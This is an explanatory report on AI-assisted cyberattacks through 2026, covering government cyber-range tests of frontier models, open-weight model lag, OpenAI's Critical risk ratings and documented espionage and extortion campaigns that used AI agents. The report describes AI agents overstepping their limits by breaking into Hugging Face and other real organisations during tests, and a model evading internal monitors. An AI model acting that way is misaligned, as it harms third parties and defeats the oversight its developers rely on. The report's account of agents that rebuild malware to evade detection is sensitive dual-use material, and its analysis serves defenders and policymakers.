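Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders will gain most in the long run. They compare language models to fuzzers, which people once feared would help attackers but which became a routine part of defence. There are good reasons to believe this, since a software maker can look for flaws before release and fix each one for every user at once. The maker also doesn't need a working exploit to fix a flaw, whereas an attacker needs one to use it. The team accepts that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI developers release such models carelessly, and expects a difficult transition in any case.

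Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, went further and said that the flaws were "finite" and that defenders could "finally find them all". One reason to doubt this is that Opus 4.6 searched thousands of Firefox's files and found 22 vulnerabilities, and within about three months a better model had found 271 more. A program that one model has searched thoroughly may still contain many flaws that a later model can find, and programmers keep adding new code.

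How quickly a fix reaches users also matters. Mozilla has its own security staff and can send an update to hundreds of millions of people, so a flaw in its software can disappear soon after discovery. Companies using Claude to repair their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for this in 2026. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers. They took about two weeks on average to patch the serious flaws they fixed, but most reports had not led to a known patch.

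A patch protects only those who install it, and publishing it helps attackers by showing them what was wrong. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the public identifiers of known flaws and the code changes that fixed them, and the model wrote working exploits on its own. One Linux exploit, which combined several flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. They estimate that a skilled researcher would previously have needed days to weeks for each flaw. The figures Coates gave Congress showed that defenders were already slower than attackers, and more patches may slow them further.

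The flaws in Anthropic's backlog existed before anyone searched for them, so the search didn't create the risk. But better models increase the chance that an attacker will find the same ones. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them, so somebody else had probably found each of those flaws independently. If attackers had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of finding any given flaw among the 4,458 each month, they would find about 45 a month. Independent discovery also makes each fix more valuable, because the fix may remove a flaw that an attacker has already found.

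Much of the work falls to maintainers. Before Project Glasswing, they were already receiving a flood of poor AI-generated reports. Several told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Ben Asher and colleagues found that Mozilla's engineers trusted reports that came with a small test case, a demonstration of the flaw and a proposed fix, because they could check these quickly. Writing a fix that a maintainer can accept is harder than triggering the flaw, because the program must still do everything it did before.

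The burden of false reports varies a lot between projects. Garrity says that the developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos Preview, of which three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. If the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without outside review had the same error rate as those the firms examined, only about 190 would be false, but maintainers would still have some 3,000 real reports to deal with. Anthropic lowered its totals in November after finding that many of its reports were duplicates, so some maintainers had apparently received the same flaw more than once.

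Defenders therefore probably already gain more than attackers in software like Firefox, which has paid engineers and automatic updates. The balance is less favourable for volunteer projects and network appliances, which often need an administrator to install each fix. GTG-10007 concentrated on appliances and security products, where one working exploit can open many organisations' networks and may keep working for weeks after the maker releases a patch.

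## 2026: test results and the danger thresholds the developers had set

Google DeepMind's early 2025 result of 11 hacking challenges solved out of 50 supported the judgment that agents were too unreliable for a long attack. Before April 2025, no model could complete the hardest challenges set by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release. These challenges normally require an expert. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time in April 2026.

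### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Such challenges test one skill at a time, whereas an intruder has to combine many. AISI therefore built a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack skills safely. The range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether a model could get in from outside.

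Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported an earlier result of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

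Small differences mean little with only ten attempts, because a model that finishes three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, provides better evidence that the newer Mythos Preview had improved. The April version never finished it and got stuck in the part made up of ordinary computers, while the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

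Small gains in reliability help explain how models went from never finishing to finishing regularly within months, because an error at any step can stop the whole attempt. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one try at each, raising its success rate per step from about 96.3% to 98.4% would double its chance of finishing from 30% to 60%.

### How fast the abilities grow

AISI measures the trend with a separate collection of self-contained hacking tasks. It times human experts on over a third of the tasks and has experts estimate how long the rest would take. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

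In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate, based on models since late 2024, was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. From Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, doubling every 4.7 months would give about 40 minutes by April 2026, but Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. The 40-minute forecast is too low for the best models, since Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat behind the best of its time, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap.

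The institute doesn't know whether the two models are outliers or the start of a faster trend. Its longest task takes 12 hours, and it has few human timings for the six long ones, so it can no longer say how long the best models' horizon is. The February estimate is more robust, because it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also limited models to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) per task, compared with 100 million on the ranges. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

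Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar result in a study with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. Together, the two studies are good evidence that progress is fast and has sped up. They are much weaker evidence about damage, because an agent that can work for twice as long gains nothing if the victim's security staff remove it in the first hour.

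### A hardened network, and the defenders who were missing

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no security staff or defensive software, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. AISI had also built an attack route into each network. AISI concluded from the April test only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once the model had access. It set out to build harder ranges.

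On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest of these ranges, which has much stronger security and no planted route. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11; an unrelated fault cut a twelfth run short. AISI had spent five months on the range. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

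The five hours in that headline came from the fastest run. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. At about $250 an hour, based on the salary that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed in their cost survey, $168 would pay for about 40 minutes of a specialist's work. The model would be more than ten times cheaper than a specialist who needed seven hours or more to take over the network. Google's danger threshold was a tenfold saving on the overall cost of a high-impact attack, but this test covers only the part inside the network. AISI also ran the test with the models' safeguards switched off, so an attacker couldn't just buy the same service.

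According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the models' other main advantages were that automated protection ran on the machines but nobody watched the network or responded to alerts, AISI had turned off an important Windows protection for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent patches. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI calling this "a position of assumed compromise", though the models had no login credentials. So Zero Energy, like the earlier ranges, is weak evidence about whether models can break in from outside.

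In other respects real networks are easier to attack. Zero Energy had no careless employees or forgotten old machines. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said it may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, though he did not take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

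The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable claim about the models' abilities, since a larger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could all improve the results. But it would be misleading as a forecast of success against real companies, because adding human defenders would lower the success rate.

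It is uncertain how much defenders would matter. Irregular, a security firm that tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, found large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in nearly every skill except avoiding detection, for which its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 52% and 51%. If evasion is still the weak point, a company that watches its network closely may be much safer than the Zero Energy result suggests. Most small companies can't afford to watch theirs around the clock.

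### Open-weight models follow within months

Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, but similar abilities soon became available elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones. The developers of closed models can at least monitor users and ban them, which is impossible with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

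In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI estimated the lag by finding the closed model that performs about as well as each open-weight model and comparing their release dates. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June. It matched Opus 4.6, from February, on the self-contained tasks and got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the range The Last Ones. AISI gives less weight to the second comparison because it has only a few ranges. The open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by about 5 months on the self-contained tasks but did worse on the range.

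Safeguards barely interfered with these tests. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help if the model fails at random, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

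Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced as an open-weight release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, just over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. That interval understates how far Kimi K3 was behind, because it completed 17 steps on average, about the same as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. The best American models averaged 28.5.

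Kimi K3 was weaker still at writing exploits. In 41 tests based on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so in about 20. A criminal who attacks badly maintained networks may not need this skill, since public exploits and stolen passwords are often enough. But the result suggests that the zero-day abilities of the best closed models spread more slowly than the ability to navigate a weak network.

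In December Haigh used a slightly shorter lag of 4 to 6 months, according to Help Net Security, and expected open-weight models to reach Astra's level of cyber capability during 2027. Adding AISI's 4 to 7 months to GPT-6 Astra's release in early September gives January to April 2027. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps. If the forecast is right, attackers will be able to use open-weight models with abilities like those in the Zero Energy test, and the argument that developers catch misuse will not apply to them.

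### What the tests say about help to a human attacker

None of these tests measured uplift directly. AISI timed human experts only to rate how hard its tasks were, and did not measure how much the Astra models could help a person attack Zero Energy. A controlled study would randomly assign people to two groups, give only one group the model, and compare how many in each group succeed and how long they take.

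A test of an agent working alone is still informative about beginners. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent succeeds on a network 60% of the time and a beginner working alone never does. If the beginner only has to state the goal and wait, they also succeed about 60% of the time with the agent, and all of that is uplift. An expert who would succeed 70% of the time alone might reach 75% with the same agent, an uplift of 5 percentage points plus any time saved. The range results are therefore more worrying as evidence about beginners than about the state groups that have run the best-known campaigns.

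The calculation assumes that the beginner can get a capable model without safeguards, gain access to a network and avoid the defenders' attention. Most beginners may well fail to meet these conditions with the best models of 2026. GTG-1002 had to build a complicated framework before its agents were of much use, whereas the Astra models needed only a goal and standard tools. If later agents need as little on real networks, the need to build such a framework, which protected victims in 2025, will largely disappear.

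### OpenAI's models reach High and Critical

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for cyber capability. This was a precaution, so it is weaker evidence than a finding that the model clearly met the definition of High.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identified it as the first model to reach that level. Specialists had tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, including one that escaped the browser's sandbox. In another test, it found and used two zero-days while working on publicly known flaws.

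There is some doubt about whether this meets OpenAI's definition. One route to Critical requires zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI described expert-led tests against two. Irregular had Astra attack real software and hardware without planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days. But it solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. Both sets of results can be right, because the testers used different targets and neither has a standard definition of "hardened".

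Zero Energy is closer to the other route, a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. Constantin reports that AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in November. The case for that rating was therefore stronger in December than at launch, although it still rested partly on a simulation without defenders.

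OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. It had delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards, and it judged them sufficient by the time it announced the rating. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the model's rules, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it still leaves 8.5% of the requests for later layers of protection to catch.

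The rating means that OpenAI no longer relied on the model being unable to cause severe harm, as OpenAI defines it. It had relied on that in April 2025, but for Astra it claimed that safeguards reduced the risk enough. The rating does not mean that Astra had caused such harm.

### Break-ins by the developers' own agents

In July 2026, during a test that required them to develop exploits, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was unprompted in the sense used here, even though OpenAI had set them a hacking task. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into real organisations'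 systems during tests.

These incidents are better evidence about ability than about damage. OpenAI's September account gives no figure for the cost of the Hugging Face breach. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet it helped to break into a real technology company. The other model and the number of agents may explain the difference. Even so, failing AISI's hardest range evidently doesn't show that a model is harmless to real organisations.

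OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used for public products at the time would have prevented the breach. It later simulated the situation, giving the models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their task. Without those safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the situation and had worked to prevent it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of over 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

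The same document reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has seen such evasion mostly under such instructions, and found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules overall. But OpenAI was relying on monitoring as a backup in case the model's restraint failed, and monitoring is a weaker backup when a model can hide its reasoning.

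## December 2025 to September 2026: spies and criminals adopt the method

Tests on simulated networks show what a model can do, but not whether attackers use it that way. In the nine months after December 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, the security firm Hunt.io and Anthropic all described intrusions in which AI did a good part of the work, so GTG-1002 was not an isolated case. The attackers included Russian spies, extortionists and at least one person working alone.

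### Amazon's report on 600 firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Firewalls control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker tried common passwords on firewalls whose login pages were open to the internet and required only a password. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, a report from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, found no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the devices.

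The attacker, probably one person or a small group, had also left attack plans, tools and victims' data on a publicly accessible server, so AWS could study the operation without access to any AI developer's records. The attacker used at least two commercial language models to write tools, plan attacks and suggest next steps. During one break-in, they gave a model the complete layout of the victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked how to reach the systems they couldn't get into.

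In several organisations the attacker took over the central system that manages user accounts and copied all the credentials in it. They also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before encrypting a victim's data, but AWS does not report that they deployed ransomware. In their own notes, the attacker recorded repeated failures against systems with up-to-date software. They couldn't work out why an exploit had failed or adapt when a network differed from the model's plan, so they moved on to easier victims.

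AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium and the operation as broad but shallow. That seems right, though the number of firewalls is weak evidence of what AI contributed, because criminals had programs for trying passwords on thousands of devices long before language models. The toolkit is better evidence, because it contained so many different programs that AWS would normally have attributed it to a well-resourced development team. AI therefore gave this attacker scale without much depth, and they relied on victims' poor security for the depth they did reach. Card had complained in 2025 that simple methods were enough to wreck most organisations, and this attacker needed little more than such methods.

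### The cases Anthropic chose to publish

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic described the most notable cyber operations it had disrupted since December 2025. Because Anthropic selected these cases, they can show only that GTG-1002 was not unique. They include examples of GTG-1002's way of working among spies, criminals and activists, but they can't establish the company's broader claim that it had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated".

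Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that security experts largely applauded the disclosures but notes that Anthropic gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects. He also quotes David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google and founded Meta's threat-disruption team. Agranovich said the public knew of these cases only because Anthropic had investigated them, and warned that companies would stop publishing such reports unless someone rewarded or required it.

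As far as Anthropic could tell, none of the attackers used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so these cases probably understate what the attackers could have done with those models. Some attackers tried to get better models. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. This is modest evidence that restricting the strongest models works, at least against criminals of this kind.

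### GTG-20006: Russian espionage with self-repairing malware

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reports linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and arms companies. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes some that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance.

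The group had written reusable instructions for Claude Code that automated most of the operation. Agents following these instructions researched and registered web addresses for phishing, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. They also ran commands inside victims' networks, moved between machines and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People chose each target and otherwise stepped in mainly to improve the instructions.

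Most unusually, the group used agents to maintain its malware. The agents checked whether security products recognised the malware and, when one did, altered and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Normally a group loses time whenever defenders learn to recognise its tools. Suppose, with invented figures, that defenders take 10 days to recognise a new version and the group needs 20 days to replace it. The group then has working malware a third of the time. If agents can replace it in one day, that share rises to about 91%.

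Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", but says attackers could outpace them "at least in theory". It does not report how quickly the agents rebuilt the malware or how much longer this kept the group hidden. Defenders can also look for suspicious behaviour, which is harder to disguise than the code.

In the largest documented theft, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also stole mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and copied mailboxes at at least two makers of drone components. In another theft it obtained a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and it spent several days working out the design and the suppliers. The identity records alone make this serious harm on the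 scale used here, though the drone data could matter more in a war.

AI probably accounts for only part of this loss. Midnight Blizzard was among the most capable spy groups before it had coding agents, and it might well have broken into the same organisations without them. The evidence suggests that AI mostly made the group faster, because agents took over maintaining its tools and processing stolen data, and that it added some scale, because people could work on other targets in the meantime. There is little evidence that AI let the group break into organisations it could not have breached before.

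### Microsoft on the hotel Wi-Fi campaign

Microsoft (2026) had described part of the same activity six weeks earlier under the name CaptiveCrunch. The attackers interfered with guest Wi-Fi at hotels and similar venues, so that some travellers saw fake update messages that installed malware. Others reached a genuine Microsoft login page with instructions that would let the attackers into their accounts. Microsoft found compromised Wi-Fi networks in several countries and attributed the campaign to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft does not say how many guests fell victim.

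Microsoft observed the group using AI "to support a significant portion of these operations", but gives few details. It inferred from one program's consistent style and thorough comments that the author might have used AI to write the code. Microsoft also thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so its account is not fully independent of Anthropic's. Its own study of the malware and the servers supports the attribution and the description of the attack, but readers still depend on Anthropic for the details of what AI did.

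Anthropic's records are most useful for understanding the attackers' aims. According to Microsoft, the security firm ReliaQuest thought the attackers wanted business travellers' accounts, a reasonable guess when the victims are hotel guests. Anthropic found that the group was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers, and that it had reached the hotels through at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi.

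Microsoft did not consider the login trick fundamentally new, and Midnight Blizzard had used versions of it since August 2024. The new element was combining it with the hotel networks, where a traveller expects to see a login page. Neither company credits AI with that idea. This again suggests that AI gave the group more speed and perhaps more scale, but not more depth.

### GTG-50014: extortion through other companies' suppliers

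ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data from large organisations and threatens to publish it. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several groups of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, which had their own tools but used similar methods.

One affiliate broke into a company that provides software over the internet and holds its customers' data. Through this provider, the affiliate extracted data from roughly 200 customer organisations. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did "nearly all of the work", according to Anthropic. The copying rate, about one set per minute, is weak evidence of skill, since a single command can copy a whole database. It is harder to find the database in an unfamiliar system and recognise that it is valuable.

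In another break-in at a software provider, the attacker took data from thousands of customer organisations. Claude helped the attacker understand the provider's systems, create powerful login tokens and build tools to copy data in bulk. This theft affected at least ten times as many organisations, but Anthropic does not describe it as nearly all the work of agents. The company calls autonomy and harm "separate axes", and says that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. In these cases, as with GTG-1002, the share of the work that AI did is a poor guide to harm.

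Other victims included a technology provider, which lost more than a terabyte of data. The criminals took millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identifiers, and put the stolen data on a public website to pressure the victim to pay. At an airline, they got into systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, but Anthropic does not say how many they copied. According to Anthropic, they claimed that at an energy company they could control the current in electric-car chargers at customers' homes.

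People still set the goals and handled the extortion, and most intrusions began with stolen credentials. One French-speaking operator built a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used an ordinary scanning program to search them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. Once inside a network, the operators often gave Claude a general goal, such as collecting customer data, and left it to work out how the victim's systems were organised.

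This delegation is some evidence of depth, because Anthropic says the operators often may not have understood the systems they were robbing. The evidence of speed is better. In one case, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. But Anthropic gives no comparable times from before these affiliates used AI, and the collective had already carried out very large thefts. A skilled criminal with full access to a badly configured cloud account can also work quickly without AI.

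Anthropic also does not say whether anyone paid a ransom. It gives figures for only two payments, rewards of $2,000 and $5,000. One attacker claimed to have collected them for reporting security flaws to companies the attacker had also broken into and extorted.

### GTG-50029: one hacktivist against political parties

The French-speaking hacktivist who took over WordPress sites with a new exploit used Claude in spring 2026 against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic found that the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets it tracked, or one in three. GTG-1002 had broken into perhaps one in ten to one in five of its targets. The difference is weak evidence of the attackers' relative ability, because GTG-1002 went after large technology companies and government agencies, which probably had better security than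 most of the hacktivist's targets.

The hacktivist directed agents that explored systems, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. The agents collected about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one platform for managing political campaigns. The hacktivist also took details of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. To hinder one victim's recovery, the hacktivist tampered with its backups so that restoring them would have restored the intruder's access.

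Claude contributed at least as much after the thefts. The hacktivist built a search engine that combined the stolen records with tens of millions of rows from earlier data breaches by other people, including health identifiers and justice-system data. It was published on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. Combining old leaks can do new harm even if every record had already been stolen, because it lets a stranger connect a person's politics with their phone number or health identifier.

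The hacktivist seems not to have wanted money. The people named in the search engine face harassment or worse, perhaps for years. The case involves far fewer records than the ShinyHunters thefts, but it may be more dangerous for each person named.

Of Anthropic's three cases, this one best supports the view that AI gives small attackers new capabilities. One person developed an exploit, kept up break-ins at several organisations and built a working search service, work that would usually take people with different skills. Anthropic writes that AI is turning low-level hacktivists into the equivalent of advanced hacking groups. But it does not say how skilled this person was before using Claude, and someone who could already program well would have gained mainly speed.

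### Stolen access and ready-made frameworks

The hacktivist ran the whole campaign for a month on stolen API keys found in publicly available software packages. These keys let a program use a model and charge the key's owner. ShinyHunters affiliates took AI keys from their victims and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

A stolen key saves the attacker money and makes them look like a legitimate customer to the developer. Checking new customers' identities does not help, and closing the account also cuts off its rightful owner. Anthropic eventually found and disrupted both operations, and it stresses that the attackers stole the keys from its customers, not from Anthropic. Still, three or four weeks is long enough to rob many organisations if each break-in takes only hours. The premise that developers catch misuse looks weaker when the misuse comes through a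 customer's account.

The second change is that by 2026 anyone could download a free attack framework originally meant for security testing. These frameworks do much of the same work as GTG-1002's, which had been the hardest part of its system to build. Anthropic found several attackers using them or adapted versions, including the hacktivist and GTG-50020. In the earlier invented example, three people spent 480 hours on a framework, which reduced the saving from their first campaign to 30%. With a ready-to-use download, that campaign would have taken 80 hours of human work instead of 800, a saving of 90%.

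Real attackers won't save that much, since they still have to adapt the software and find a way in. But the preparation required was a good reason to expect that GTG-1002's method would remain limited to well-organised groups, and that reason is now much weaker.

### What 832 banned accounts show about ordinary misuse

The study by Guru and colleagues covers a broader group of attackers than the cases Anthropic chose. It examines 832 accounts that Anthropic's automated systems and investigators caught over the year to March 2026. The team matched a summary of each account's activity to MITRE's catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. It found malware development in 560 accounts, or 67.3%.

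Each account's risk score combines the threat the person seemed to pose, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add the three parts instead of multiplying them. If they multiplied, a zero for impact would make the whole score zero, and someone who had built dangerous malware but not yet used it would appear harmless. Because the parts are added, an account can get a high score even if there were no victims. The score helps identify which accounts deserve attention, and the team warns that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

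The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The team acknowledges that better detection may have contributed. If the whole rise came from changes in how Anthropic found and selected accounts, that process would have had to favour riskier accounts about two and a half times as strongly in the second half as in the first. This is possible, since the company was building new detection systems then, but it would be a large change, so some of the rise is probably real.

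Other changes in the data fit this. Observations of people looking for user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and of automated data theft by 6.2%, while the development of tools and malware fell by 12%. People were slowly shifting from preparing attacks with Claude to carrying them out with it. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their data cover only a selected subset of banned accounts, so they cannot establish that.

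The number of techniques an account used was a weak guide to how dangerous the attacker was. Its correlation with the risk score was only 0.27, so it explains about 7% of the variation in risk. The median account used 16 techniques, which the team says might have suggested a well-resourced and mature operation five years earlier, and some low-risk accounts used more than 30.

The likely reason is that a model can supply a technique to anyone who asks, so a long list of techniques may no longer show what an attacker has learned. The attacker in the AWS case, for example, had many tools and detailed plans but little ability to adapt them when they failed.

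Technical skill was hardly a better guide to risk. Guru and colleagues removed it from the risk score to avoid counting it twice, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. Most accounts (80%) had used Claude Code, but choosing it over the ordinary chat assistant made no measurable difference. Hands-on work inside a victim's network, such as lateral movement, remained the best sign of risk, though this may be partly because the score gives such work more weight.

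These findings suggest that the September cases are extreme examples of a real shift, while most attackers still did less with Claude. They also partly support Anthropic's later claim that an attack's sophistication no longer reveals who is behind it, but the study compared skill and techniques with risk and did not test whether investigators could tell a state group from a criminal.

### Google's six-hour case and the exposed servers

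In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were showing interest in agents, but that it had not yet seen evidence of their use in real attacks. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described GTG-1002, whose agents ran on Anthropic's model rather than Google's. By May Google was describing a shift by attackers to the "industrial-scale application" of AI.

Its September report contained a case from the second quarter of 2026. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up several agents there. The attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials from other organisations and people in less than six hours. The agents managed the search for weak systems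 and fixed problems as they arose. Because the attack came from the first organisation's cloud systems, its traffic looked legitimate.

The attacker mainly gained speed. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers considered the case important because the agents worked quickly and independently, not because they used any new technique. The attack also yielded thousands of credentials in six hours, though that time may not include all the human effort. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes the instructions as "preconfigured", so the attacker had apparently prepared at least some of them beforehand, and the first break-in also came before the six hours began. Google does not say how many of the stolen credentials anyone later used.

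Google also found a server on which another automated system was managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys. Help Net Security reports that a Chinese espionage group tried to build an attack framework with Gemini, but Google disabled the group's accounts before it had built one.

Hunt.io found traces of a campaign that had got further. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), which relies on another outlet's account, reports that in June the firm identified 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' logs. The attackers had used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model to rework exploits, evade defences and write phishing pages. They took employee data from a Thai government system and broke into an Afghan government system for citizens' complaints. They also attacked companies in Taiwan and financial firms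 on three continents.

The logs make this useful evidence from outside the AI companies, but the published summary does not show how much the models did alone. Most of the listed uses are help with programming, which suggests the models sped up the work. SC Media describes the attackers as intermediate to advanced in skill, so they may have needed little help to reach the same victims. The link to China is also fairly weak because it rests on methods consistent with those of Chinese groups.

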